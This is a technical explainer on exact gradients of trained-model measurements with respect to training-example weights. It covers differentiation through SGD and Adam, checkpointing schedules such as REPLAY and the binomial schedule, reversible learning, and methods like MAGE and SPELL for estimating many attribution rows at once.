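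Franceschi and colleagues' analysis shows that forward mode takes longer as the number of inputs grows, while reverse mode takes a constant multiple of the training time. In their example, the only inputs are a learning rate and a momentum setting, so forward mode takes about as long as reverse mode. It also needs much less memory because it doesn't need old states, and it provides a gradient during training, so they could adjust the settings during a run. With example weights, there are thousands or millions of inputs and often one output of interest, so reverse mode is the natural choice.

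*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) derives equations of the same kind for training with infinitely small steps. It forms a matrix of how the loss at each of many points responds to the weight of each training example. After a correction that keeps only relative differences among examples, it uses the matrix's diagonal to estimate the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The paper counts the calculation as a single backward solve, but that solve covers as many losses as there are training examples.

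### Extending the state to Adam

Adam's state also includes the running averages m and v, so it contains three numbers for each parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, start both averages at zero, which makes them too small early in training, and correct for this by dividing each by a factor that approaches 1. If mₜ₊₁ and vₜ₊₁ are the averages after step t has updated them, the rest of the step is

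m̂ = mₜ₊₁ / (1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹) and v̂ = vₜ₊₁ / (1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Every operation applies to each parameter separately. The suggested constants are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

Both recursions stay the same for this larger state. Write a prime for the derivative with respect to wᵢ. Differentiating the gradient, the two averages and the parameter update in turn gives

g′ₜ = Hₜθ′ₜ + ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), with the second term only if example i is in the minibatch

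m′ₜ₊₁ = β₁m′ₜ + (1 − β₁)g′ₜ

v′ₜ₊₁ = β₂v′ₜ + 2(1 − β₂)gₜg′ₜ

θ′ₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − ηₜ · [m̂′ / (√v̂ + ε) − m̂v̂′ / (2√v̂(√v̂ + ε)²)]

Here m̂′ and v̂′ are m′ₜ₊₁ and v′ₜ₊₁ divided by the same correction factors as before. The first term in the bracket is the change in the average gradient, and the second is the change in the scale by which Adam divides it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent equations for AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

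Adam's first step shows why the averages must be part of the state. At that step m̂ equals the gradient and v̂ equals its square, so the parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. If the one-parameter example used Adam with a learning rate of 0.25, the parameter would go from 0 to 0.25 whether w₁ was 1 or 1.01, so its sensitivity to w₁ after one step would be practically zero. But the change in weight also alters m and v, which affect the next step. Extra weight on the first example at step 0 alone lowers the parameter after step 1 by about 0.004 per unit of weight, an effect that a program tracking only θ would miss. The parameter is lower because the extra weight raises √v̂ by a larger percentage than the size of m̂, which shortens the second step.

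Adam's rescaling also means that multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves its steps unchanged apart from the effect of ε, as Kingma and Ba point out. Raising all the example weights by 1% therefore barely changes the training run, provided that the weights multiply the whole training loss. The entries of the exact gradient must then add up to nearly zero, which is a useful check on a program. With SGD the sum need not be near zero, and in the one-parameter run it is 0.75. When random examples lose their weight and the code still divides by the original batch size, SGD's steps become uniformly shorter. Adam largely cancels this shortening.

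The slope of the square root in Adam's update becomes infinite as v̂ approaches zero, and v̂ is zero for any parameter whose gradients have all been zero so far. Adam's usual ε doesn't help because it is outside the root. Optax, a library of optimizers, offers a second constant inside the root, which is needed for gradients through Adam according to its documentation. This constant is zero by default, so a researcher has to set it before training. Adding it only for the backward pass would differentiate a different update from the one used in training.

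The formula also has to match the optimizer that trained the model. Deng and colleagues scored training examples from AdamW runs with both the SGD formula and the AdamW formula. They compared the scores with the effect of leaving each example out of a single step and repeating the rest of training. For GPT-2, a small language model, switching to the AdamW formula raised the Spearman correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest of three learning rates. For a small image network, it raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.51 at the middle learning rate. Both versions used a simplified Hessian, so neither gave an exact gradient, and the comparison mainly shows how much the choice of optimizer formula matters.

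### From recurrent networks to training examples

The reverse recursion is older than its use on training data. Werbos presented backpropagation to the Harvard faculty in 1972. When they doubted the complicated calculations, he proved a chain rule for any system that computes its quantities in a fixed order. The first practical application, in 1974, was a model for predicting nationalism and social communications. Backpropagation through time applies the rule to a system whose state at one moment feeds into the next, such as a neural network with memory. A training run has the same structure, since each optimizer step starts from the state that the previous step produced.

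Forward calculation was also known. According to Werbos, it gives exact derivatives but needs an entire Jacobian matrix, which requires far more computation for large networks. Franceschi and colleagues identify their reverse recursion with backpropagation through time and their forward recursion with real-time recurrent learning, a method for recurrent networks that Williams and Zipser published in 1989.

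In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) differentiated through SGD with momentum in reverse mode to tune thousands of hyperparameters, including separate learning rates for different steps. Two years later, Franceschi and colleagues treated the weight of each training example as a hyperparameter. They gave wrong labels to 2,500 of 5,000 images of handwritten digits, then used reverse mode to adjust all 5,000 weights to improve the model's performance on a separate set of correctly labelled images. A limit on the total weight pushed many weights to zero, and the method could identify the mislabelled images. They computed the gradient with respect to example weights, but used it to improve those weights rather than to predict the effect of deleting an example.

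Hara and colleagues used it for that second purpose in 2019. They estimated how the final parameters would change if SGD skipped one example and everything else stayed the same, approximating the change with the product of I − ηH factors. Their score estimates the effect of removing the example, so it has the opposite sign to ∂f/∂wᵢ. They also average over the minibatch, which puts the original batch size in the denominator. Apart from these two differences, their formula is the exact gradient for plain SGD.

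They aimed to find harmful training images. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, removing the images with the worst scores significantly lowered the error on test images. In these experiments, however, they retrained on all the data for the first 19 epochs and left out the chosen images only in the last one.

### What "exact" covers

An exact gradient is the derivative of the actual training calculation, evaluated with the states, minibatches and learning rates of that run. It doesn't simplify the Hessian, skip steps or assume that training reached a minimum. The only numerical error is rounding, and Deng and colleagues found that rounding and variation between GPU runs made up a relatively small part of the total error in their predictions.

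The calculation requires every training step and the final measurement to be differentiable. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between wrong and right, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and researchers use the loss or the probability of the correct answer instead. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so software assigns it a value there. Elsewhere, the derivative is calculated with each unit kept on its current side of zero, so it leaves out the effect of units that would switch on or off after a larger change in the weights.

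Above all, an exact derivative is not an exact prediction of a deletion. The one-parameter run has no rounding problems and no ReLU units, and its derivative with respect to w₁ is exactly −0.0625. These are the predicted and actual changes in the final parameter as the first example loses weight:

| New value of w₁ | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.0063 | +0.0056 |
| 0.5 | +0.0313 | +0.0137 |
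| 0 | +0.0625 | −0.0156 |

The prediction is accurate for a small reduction but has the wrong sign for the full deletion. Deleting the first example removes its early upward push of 0.25 and its late downward pull of 0.125. It also removes the example's curvature, so each step multiplies a displacement by 0.75 instead of 0.5. Losing the early push lowers the final parameter by 0.25 · 0.75², or about 0.141, which outweighs the 0.125 gained from losing the late pull. The derivative uses the old factor of 0.5, which gives a decrease of only 0.0625 from losing the early push.

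Hara and colleagues found a similar gap in small models. They trained on 200 examples, repeated the run without each example in turn, and compared the effects with their scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. For logistic regression on three datasets, tau averaged between 0.93 and 0.95. For small neural networks it averaged between 0.45 and 0.75, still better than the 0.27 to 0.54 for Koh and Liang's method. Because the scores were exact derivatives of these SGD runs, most of the disagreement must come from using a derivative to predict the effect of a deletion.

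Their theory also gives much weaker guarantees for neural networks. When the loss is smooth and curves upward in every direction, they bound the error by a quantity that shrinks as training continues after the example's step. For other smooth losses, with a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, their bound grows exponentially with √T. The true error may be far smaller, but the bound does not rule out a large error in a long run.

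## What one exact gradient costs in memory and compute

The backward pass goes from the last training step to the first, so it needs the optimizer states in reverse order. Ordinary training code overwrites each state with the next, so only the final state, s_T, remains at the end. The backward pass can't use s_T in place of the earlier states, because the examples' gradients and the Hessian change as the parameters move.

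Reverse mode has the same difficulty outside machine learning. Applying it to MITgcm, a computer model of ocean and atmosphere circulation, also requires storing the simulation's intermediate states or recomputing them. The methods below all give the same gradient, apart from rounding, but differ in how much they store and how many training steps they repeat.

### Storing everything

The most direct method is to treat the whole training run as one function and pass it to automatic differentiation software, which records the intermediate results of every operation. Most of these are activations, the values that each layer computes from a batch of examples. Engstrom and colleagues note that the record would take terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits.

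Most of the record is unnecessary, because one step affects the next only through the optimizer state. A program can store only the states during training. In the backward pass, it loads one state at a time, reruns the step that follows while recording the operations, differentiates that step and discards the record. If the activations of one step take A bytes and a state takes S bytes, this reduces the memory for T steps from T · (A + S) to A + T · S. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that A is typically much larger than S, so the saving is substantial.

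The states alone can still take too much space. Adam's state has three numbers per parameter, and a 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so a model with 2 billion parameters needs

2 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 24 GB per state.

Storing every state takes about 24 TB for a 1,000-step run and 2.4 petabytes for a 100,000-step run. The A100, a GPU common in this research, has at most 80 GB of memory. The backward pass must also store the gradient λ, which is as large as a state and takes another 24 GB, regardless of how the states are obtained.

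### Checkpoints at two levels

At the other extreme, a program can store only s₀ and rerun training from the beginning each time it needs a state. This takes almost no storage, but the number of steps grows with the square of T (*Differentiate Everything with a Reversible Embeded Domain-Specific Language*, 2020). For a 1,000-step training run, the program must rerun 999 + 998 + … + 1 steps, or about 500,000.

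Checkpointing lies between these extremes. A simple version stores every other state and recomputes the rest, which halves the storage and adds T/2 steps. A much better one uses two levels. For a run of 1,000 steps:

1. Train the model and save every 32nd state, which gives 32 checkpoints.
2. Return to the last checkpoint and replay the steps that follow it, this time keeping every state.
3. Differentiate those steps in reverse order and delete their states.
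4. Move to the checkpoint before and repeat.

Storage holds at most 32 checkpoints and the 31 other states of one segment at once. Those 63 states take about 1.5 TB instead of 24 TB. The program replays each segment only once, so the extra compute is about that of one training run. In general, this method stores about 2√T states.

### The binomial schedule

The two-level method leaves storage unused. Once the backward pass has finished with the end of the run, the program could reuse the space that held the later checkpoints for new ones in the part that remains. In *Optimal program execution reversal*, Griewank and Walther (2000) studied how to place checkpoints to minimize both their number and the number of times a program repeats its steps.

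The resulting schedule follows a binomial coefficient. With c checkpoints, and no step repeated more than r times, the longest run that a program can reverse has

C(c + r, c) = (c + r)! / (c! · r!)

steps, a rule that *New algorithms for optimal online checkpointing* also uses. The starting state counts as one of the checkpoints. Ten checkpoints and four repetitions therefore cover C(14, 4) = 14 · 13 · 12 · 11 / 24 = 1,001 steps.

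The formula follows from where the program puts the next checkpoint. In the example, the program saves it after step 286, which leaves nine checkpoints for the remaining 715 steps. Nine checkpoints with four repetitions cover C(13, 4) = 715 steps. After the backward pass has finished those steps, all ten checkpoints are available for the first 286. The program has already used one of the four permitted repetitions to get past these early steps, so it has three left. Ten checkpoints with three repetitions cover C(13, 3) = 286 steps. The same reasoning applies within each part.

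Some steps need fewer than four repetitions. *Optimal Checkpointing for Adjoint Multistage Time-Stepping Schemes* (2021) gives the minimum total for m steps as r · m − C(c + r, r − 1). For 1,001 steps this is 4,004 − 364 = 3,640, or about 3.6 training runs. The 2-billion-parameter example needs only 240 GB of storage.

The number of steps the schedule can cover grows very quickly. With ten checkpoints, four repetitions cover 1,001 steps and ten repetitions cover 184,756, so a run about 185 times longer needs the same storage and two and a half times as many repetitions.

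### REPLAY's tree

REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, uses a simpler recursive schedule to supply the states. It splits the training run into k segments and stores the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment into k smaller ones in the same way, and continues until each piece is a single step. The states form a tree in which each node has k children. The tree is "lazy" because REPLAY computes a node's children only when the backward pass reaches that node.

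A small example with k = 2 and eight states, s₀ to s₇, shows the order of work. Step t goes from sₜ to sₜ₊₁.

| Action | Steps run | States in storage | What the backward pass then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from s₀ to s₄ | 4 | s₀, s₄ | – |
| Train from s₄ to s₆ | 2 | s₀, s₄, s₆ | – |
| Train from s₆ to s₇ | 1 | s₀, s₄, s₆, s₇ | Takes the gradient of the measurement at s₇ and differentiates step 6 |
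| Replay from s₄ to s₅ | 1 | s₀, s₄, s₅ | Differentiates steps 5 and 4 |
| Replay from s₀ to s₂ | 2 | s₀, s₂ | – |
| Replay from s₂ to s₃ | 1 | s₀, s₂, s₃ | Differentiates steps 3 and 2 |
| Replay from s₀ to s₁ | 1 | s₀, s₁ | Differentiates steps 1 and 0 |

The first three rows are the original training run of seven steps. The remaining rows repeat five steps, and the program never stores more than four states.

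The tree has log_k(T) levels, and the program stores at most k states on each, so it stores at most k · log_k(T) states in total. Each level requires at most T training steps. Differentiating the steps requires running each one once more, so the total compute is at most 1 + log_k(T) training runs.

For about 1,000 steps and k = 10, REPLAY uses three levels and stores at most about 30 states, or 720 GB. The exact maximum is 28, because a node and its first child are the same state. The three levels take 900 steps each, or 2,700 in total, including the original training. The program also reruns 1,000 steps while differentiating them, which brings the total to 3,700 steps, or 3.7 training runs, slightly below the bound of four.

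Changing k gives several of the other methods. With k = √T, the tree becomes the two-level method above. With k = T, it stores every state. With k = 2, it halves the run repeatedly, a strategy that *Divide-and-Conquer Checkpointing for Arbitrary Programs with No User Annotation* (2017) applies to programs in general. The table compares the choices for the 2-billion-parameter model. Its last column includes the original training but excludes the steps the program reruns while differentiating them, which are the same for every method.

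| Method, for about 1,000 steps | States stored | Storage | Steps run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting state | 1 | 24 GB | 500,000 |
| Binomial schedule, 10 checkpoints | 10 | 240 GB | 3,600 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | about 30 | 720 GB | 2,700 |
| Two levels | 63 | 1.5 TB | 2,000 |
| Every state | 1,000 | 24 TB | 1,000 |

REPLAY is slightly suboptimal because it doesn't reuse all the space it frees. With 28 checkpoints, the binomial schedule would need about 2,530 steps instead of 2,700. The difference matters little, because differentiating the steps takes a large share of the compute under either schedule. The main advance over storing every state is that storage grows with the logarithm of the run's length. For 100,000 steps and k = 10, REPLAY stores at most 50 states, or 1.2 TB, and needs six training runs.

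### Running the optimizer backwards

A program could do without checkpoints altogether if it could undo each training step. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, the 2015 paper by Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, does this for SGD with momentum. This optimizer keeps a velocity v for each parameter, which is a fading average of past steps:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ − (1 − β) · gₜ

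θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · vₜ₊₁

The constant β is a little below 1. Given θₜ₊₁ and vₜ₊₁, the program first recovers the old parameters, then recomputes the gradient gₜ at those parameters, and finally recovers the old velocity:

θₜ = θₜ₊₁ − η · vₜ₊₁

vₜ = (vₜ₊₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ) / β

Plain SGD can't be reversed this way because its step is η times the gradient at θₜ, so undoing the step requires a gradient at parameters the program doesn't yet have. With momentum, the velocity records how far the parameters moved.

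This simple reversal fails on a real computer. Multiplying by β shrinks the velocity, and its last digits are lost because the computer stores only a fixed number of them. With β = ½ and whole numbers, for example, 16 and 17 both become 8. The reversed run divides by β at every step, which enlarges any error. With β = 0.9, the divisions alone make an error about 38,000 times larger over 100 steps, so the run ends far from the true starting point.

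Losing information is part of how training works. Momentum has to fade for the parameters to settle, just as a rolling ball needs friction to come to rest. So many different starting states lead to nearly the same final state, which cannot contain enough information to tell them apart.

The paper's solution is to save exactly the information that each multiplication destroys. This amounts to log₂(1/β) bits per parameter per step, or one bit for β = ½ but only 0.152 bits for β = 0.9. Saving a fraction of a bit requires some care. The method represents parameters and velocities as 64-bit whole numbers with an implied decimal point and writes β as a fraction, such as 9/10. It also keeps a whole number called the buffer for the lost digits. Suppose that the velocity is 12,347 and the buffer is 5:

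1. Divide the velocity by 10, which gives 1,234 and a remainder of 7.
2. Append the remainder to the buffer, which becomes 5 · 10 + 7 = 57.
3. Multiply the velocity by 9, which gives 11,106.
4. Divide the buffer by 9, which gives 6 and a remainder of 3. Add this remainder to the velocity, which becomes 11,109.

The result, 11,109, is close to 0.9 · 12,347 = 11,112.3, and each operation is reversible. Dividing 11,109 by 9 gives 1,234 with remainder 3, which restores the buffer to 6 · 9 + 3 = 57. The last digit of 57 is the missing 7, so the velocity returns to 12,347 and the buffer to 5. The fourth step keeps the buffer small by storing part of it in the velocity. On average, the buffer grows by a factor of 10/9 per step, or 0.152 bits.

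The buffers take about 200 times less memory than storing a 32-bit number for each parameter at every step when β = 0.9, and about 1,000 times less when β = 0.98. For 2 billion parameters and 1,000 steps with β = 0.9, they would take 38 GB. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams state in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization with Reversible Learning*, the slides for their paper, that computing the gradient takes only twice as long as ordinary training.

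Despite these figures, reversal hasn't become the standard method. Engstrom and colleagues say they don't use it because many optimizers are not reversible and reversal causes problems with numerical precision. Exact reversal needs fixed-point numbers, which large-scale training software does not support. The choice of optimizer is probably the smaller obstacle. Adam moves the parameters by an amount that depends only on its updated averages, so the same algebra can undo an Adam step, and the 2015 paper suggests extending the method to Adam. But exact reversal would still require rebuilding the training arithmetic to use fixed-point numbers, while checkpointing works with existing optimizers and number formats as long as training is reproducible.

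The original argument against checkpointing has also weakened. The 2015 paper rejects checkpointing as needing too much memory for large networks that train for thousands of steps, but the binomial and REPLAY schedules store only tens of states for such runs. The buffers grow in proportion to the length of the run and would reach 3.8 TB at 100,000 steps for the 2-billion-parameter model. Ten checkpoints for the same model, trained using SGD with momentum, would take 160 GB, but the program would have to repeat many more steps.

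### A backward pass over a backward pass

Besides supplying the states, the computation has to differentiate each training step. The step itself contains a backward pass, so differentiating it requires a backward pass over a backward pass. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass takes two thirds of the operations in a training step, so differentiating one step takes about as much compute as 1.3 to 2 training steps. For a training run of 1,000 steps with k = 10, REPLAY also runs 2,700 ordinary steps, which brings the total to roughly the compute of 4 to 4.7 training runs.

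Ilyas and Engstrom found that one gradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For their image classifier, this took 15 minutes on a single A100. The developers of Bergson, an open-source library that includes the method, report the same range. The figure applies to one measurement and assumes enough storage to keep the number of replays low. With k = 2 and about 1,000 steps, supplying the states alone would take about as much compute as five training runs.

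Operation counts also leave out two things that make ordinary training fast. One is low precision. Language models usually train with 16-bit numbers, but the REPLAY code needs 32-bit numbers or TF32, a format that stores 32 bits but multiplies with fewer digits. This requirement could be hard to avoid, because a gradient through a thousand steps is a long chain of products in which rounding errors can build up.

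The effect of higher precision on run time depends on the model and the number format. *Numerical Stability*, a page in the Bergson library's documentation, reports the time to collect ordinary gradients from 500 documents on an A100. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this took 45.5 seconds with 16-bit numbers, 51.3 seconds with TF32 and 131.8 seconds with full 32-bit numbers. For a 160-million-parameter model, full 32-bit precision took only 13% longer than 16-bit, and TF32 was faster than 16-bit. These times don't include a second backward pass, so they show only the effect of the number format.

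The other missing advantage is fused attention. Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so 8,192 tokens produce a table of 67 million entries, which takes 268 MB in 32-bit numbers. Each layer produces many such tables per text. Programs such as FlashAttention combine the attention operations and process the table in small blocks, so they never store all of it. They cover the forward pass and the ordinary backward pass, but Engstrom and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no such program existed for a backward pass over a backward pass. Without one, the software must use slower attention code that needs more memory.

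The ratio of three to five therefore depends on the training run used for comparison. If the original run uses 16-bit numbers and fused attention, while the replay and backward pass use neither, the ratio in hours can be higher than the ratio in operations. The replay also has to reproduce the original states, so it is simplest to use the slower settings for the original run too.

### Cheaper differentiation of one step

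Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MixFlow-MG, which reduces the memory needed to differentiate a training step by changing how the program multiplies a vector by the Hessian. The usual code differentiates the inner product of the gradient and that vector. This puts one reverse-mode calculation inside another, so the software has to keep the intermediate results of both the forward pass and the inner backward pass.

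The product Hu is also the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction u. Forward mode can compute this rate alongside the gradient, so the program can discard the results of the inner backward pass as it goes. For the earlier example of L = x²y and u = (1, 2), the gradient is (2xy, x²). Moving x by ε and y by 2ε changes it at the rate (2y + 4x, 2x), which is again (10, 2) at x = 1 and y = 3. The backward pass through training needs λH rather than Hλ, but the two contain the same numbers because the Hessian is symmetric.

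With plain SGD, each step that uses example i contributes −η times the inner product of λₜ₊₁ and ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) to the gradient with respect to that example's weight. This inner product is the rate at which the example's loss changes as the parameters move in the direction λₜ₊₁, so one forward-mode pass can compute it for all the examples in the minibatch.

Existing software doesn't make this change by itself. The programmer has to separate the gradient calculation from the rest of the optimizer step and give it its own differentiation rule, which takes a few lines of code. Kemaev and colleagues combined it with two other savings:

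- They recompute the activations one network block at a time. With forward mode on the outside, the program doesn't have to store checkpoints between blocks, so the memory no longer grows with the number of layers.
- They store each step's gradient along with its state, so the backward pass doesn't have to compute that gradient again. For the 2-billion-parameter model this would add 8 GB to each stored state.

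Tests of the method used language models with 57 to 306 million parameters and three kinds of input: learning rates, starting parameters, and weights on the training loss that a second network computes. The temporary memory for differentiating a step fell by about three quarters or more in 80% of the configurations, and by over 90% in the best cases. Time fell by a median of 12% and at most 25%. The memory saving grew with model size, and for the largest models, of up to 16 billion parameters, it was about tenfold on GPUs and over twentyfold on TPUs, Google's training chips.

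These runs had only two, four or eight training steps. In a longer run, MixFlow-MG would reduce the memory needed to differentiate each step, but the program would still have to store the same number of optimizer states, which take 24 GB each in the running example. A gradient through a thousand steps would therefore still need a checkpoint schedule.

### Spreading the calculation over several GPUs

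Ordinary training code for large models splits the work among many GPUs, but extending this to exact gradients took additional software. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a library, developed by the research group EleutherAI, and calls its version of Ilyas and Engstrom's method the first open-source one.

Bergson uses fully sharded data parallelism. Each GPU permanently holds only a fraction of the parameters and optimizer state, and it collects the rest of each layer from the other GPUs just before it needs it. With eight GPUs, a 24 GB state takes 3 GB on each. The backward pass has to differentiate this exchange of data once, and the gradient through training has to differentiate it twice. PyTorch's standard code couldn't differentiate it twice, so Bergson's developers wrote a patch. Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution* describes the patch. The developers also use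 an optimizer that returns a new state instead of overwriting the old one, so that automatic differentiation can follow each update.

The library offers two checkpoint schedules. REPLAY's schedule needs storage that grows as log T and compute that grows as T log T. The other stores about √T states. Quirke and colleagues say its compute grows in proportion to T, but the documentation gives the recomputation as T√T. The lower figure matches the two-level method, which replays each segment once and keeps all its states. The higher figure would apply if the program kept only the checkpoints and replayed from the nearest earlier one to reach each state. For 1,000 steps, that would mean repeating about 15,000 steps instead of about 1,000.

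According to Bergson's *Training*, the developers have not tested the trainer on models above 7 billion parameters. For very large runs, they suggest training with a faster library and using Bergson only for the backward pass. This would avoid slowing down the original training, but if the two programs round differently, the replay will drift from the original run after each checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints would limit the drift but require more storage.

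### What the billion-parameter experiments differentiate

The largest experiments so far avoid most of the memory problem by training only a small part of the model. Ilyas and Engstrom computed exact gradients for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, but they fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA leaves each large matrix W of the model unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B · A. Training adjusts only B and A. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it has 4.2 million entries. B and A together have 524,000 entries, an eighth as many, at rank 128, which Engstrom and colleagues used for the same model, and 131,000 at rank 32.

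The optimizer state contains only the parameters that training changes, so its size is proportional to their number. If the adapters had 200 million parameters, a state would take 2.4 GB instead of 24 GB. REPLAY's 30 states would then take 72 GB, which would just fit on one 80 GB A100 with nothing else in memory. The 24 TB calculated earlier therefore applies to training all 2 billion parameters, which the Gemma experiments did not do. Ilyas and Engstrom's GPT-2 model has 125 million parameters, so a full Adam state takes only 1.5 GB.

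Quirke and colleagues also used adapters for their run with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained rank-32 adapters in 32-bit precision on 130 million tokens, or about 990 steps with 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch.

Adapters reduce compute much less than storage. Every forward pass still runs through the whole model, and so does most of each backward pass, because gradients must pass through the unchanged matrices to reach the adapters in earlier layers. The gradient also covers only the fine-tuning data. The original training data shaped the unchanged matrices before fine-tuning began, so its effect is part of the fixed starting point and its examples have no weights to differentiate with respect to.

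## Exact gradients for many predictions at once

Three to five training runs' worth of compute buys the exact gradient of one measurement. Researchers usually have many measurements, such as the losses on 500 test images. Stacking their gradients gives the influence matrix Y, with one row per measurement and one column per training example. By the chain rule it is a product of two matrices:

Y = VᵀJ

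J is the Jacobian of the trained parameters with respect to the example weights. V has one column v_q per measurement, the gradient of measurement q with respect to the trained parameters. V takes little compute, because each column needs only one ordinary backward pass through the trained model. J is far too large to build, although Y for 500 test images and 50,000 training images has only 25 million entries.

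Reverse mode starts from v_qᵀ at the end of training and returns v_qᵀJ, which is row q of Y, without building J. Each row has a different starting vector, so k rows take k passes. Ilyas and Engstrom found that for a single test image, TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence-function method with a simplified Hessian) took 20 to 100 times as long as their exact method. But the running time of those two stays roughly constant as test images are added, so exact gradients become slower somewhere between 20 and 100 images. At 15 minutes per gradient, exact gradients for 500 images take 125 hours on one GPU.

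### One pass for any combination of rows

Every step of the reverse pass is linear in the vector it carries. Starting from a weighted sum of measurement gradients, Vz, therefore returns the same weighted sum of rows:

(Vz)ᵀJ = zᵀY

With equal weights in z, one pass gives the gradient of the average test loss, but the gradients of the individual test losses can't be recovered from it.

Forward mode, by contrast, can compute how changing all the example weights together in some direction u shifts every parameter. The earlier forward recursion carried one column for every training example, but here it needs only a single column, which at the end of training equals Ju, the shift in the parameters. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of examples.

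Chen and colleagues combine the two modes to estimate all the rows from a few passes. Take two measurements and two training examples, with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2) that nobody knows yet. A reverse pass with z = (1, 1) returns their sum, u = (4, 2). The best estimate of a row that uses only u is the row's projection onto u:

Ŷ_q = (Y_q · u) / (u · u) · u

The inner product Y_q · u equals v_q · (Ju), so we can compute it without knowing the row Y_q. One forward pass in the direction u gives Ju, which is enough to compute the inner product for every measurement. Here the inner products are 12 and 8, and u · u is 20, so the estimates are 0.6u = (2.4, 1.2) and 0.4u = (1.6, 0.8). Each further round measures another combination, and the method projects every row onto the span of all the combinations measured so far.

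### Reconstructing the matrix or predicting retraining

Which combinations to measure depends on the goal. One goal is to reconstruct Y, with the error summed over all its entries. For a projection, the squared error of a row is its squared length minus the squared length of its estimate, so a long row can contribute far more error than a short one. For example, if the rows are (100, 0) and (0, 1), measuring only the first leaves a relative error of 1%, but the estimate for the second row is all zeros.

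The other goal is a high LDS, which averages over measurements and ignores their scale. Chen and colleagues show that the LDS of a row is roughly the length of the estimated row divided by the length of the true row. To show this, they replace the rank correlation with an ordinary one and the retrained results with the exact-gradient predictions. For randomly chosen removals, the correlation between two predictions then equals the correlation between the corresponding rows. Because the entries of a row average nearly zero, this correlation is close to the cosine of the angle between the row and its projection. That cosine is the projection's length divided by the row's length. In the example above, the ratios are 0.89 and 0.80.

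The distinction matters because real rows vary widely in length. Among 1,000 test images, the lengths spanned 8.6 orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter of the rows held 99.2% of the total squared length. A test image that the model classifies with near certainty has a tiny loss gradient, so its row is short. Ranking the rows by the length of v_q gave almost the same order as ranking them by their own length, with a correlation of 0.999, so a researcher can check the imbalance before running any pass.

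The two methods that Chen and colleagues propose differ only in how they choose z:

- MAGE aims at reconstruction. The ideal first choice would be the z of unit length that makes zᵀY longest, but finding it requires Y. MAGE instead makes Vz longest, which needs only the k × k table VᵀV, and takes the eigenvectors of that table in order. This works well if J roughly preserves lengths and angles.
- SPELL aims at the LDS. It divides each measurement by an estimate of its row's length, so that short rows count as much as long ones. The estimate is the length of the part measured so far, with a floor so that one badly underestimated row can't take over the next pass. SPELL follows MAGE for the first tenth of the rounds, or at least ten, because the early estimates are unreliable.

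### What a tenth of the passes buys

Chen and colleagues computed every row exactly, then compared both methods with those rows in two settings. The first was a ResNet-9, a small image network, trained from scratch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Training took 2,000 steps of SGD with momentum, and the results are averaged over ten seeds. The second was a 92-million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The test covered only its fine-tuning, which took 256 steps of AdamW on 2,048 passages, and the results are averaged over four runs. The table shows results for 500 measurements, and its LDS columns use models retrained without a random 1% of the data.

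| Method | CIFAR-10: relative error, 50 passes | CIFAR-10: LDS, 50 passes | CIFAR-10: LDS, 100 passes | TinyStories: relative error, 50 passes | TinyStories: LDS, 50 passes | TinyStories: LDS, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
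| Principal components of V | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Individual measurements | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Each method performs best on its own goal. On CIFAR-10, however, all 500 passes give an LDS of 0.91. SPELL reaches 37% of that score with a tenth of the passes and half of it with a fifth. On TinyStories, it reaches 39% of the attainable score with a tenth of the passes. A correlation of 0.34 also accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the ranks, compared with 83% for a correlation of 0.91.

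Better combinations would help only a little. Chen and colleagues computed the best 50 directions for equally weighted rows, using the full matrix, which a real user wouldn't have, and the LDS on CIFAR-10 rose only to 0.39. The rows apparently have little in common. If 500 rows were all at right angles to one another, 50 directions could capture a tenth of their total squared length. If that were spread evenly, each row would have a cosine of √0.1, or about 0.32, with its projection onto those directions. SPELL does only a little better than this, so most of its score comes from spreading the directions evenly across the measurements, and little from structure they share.

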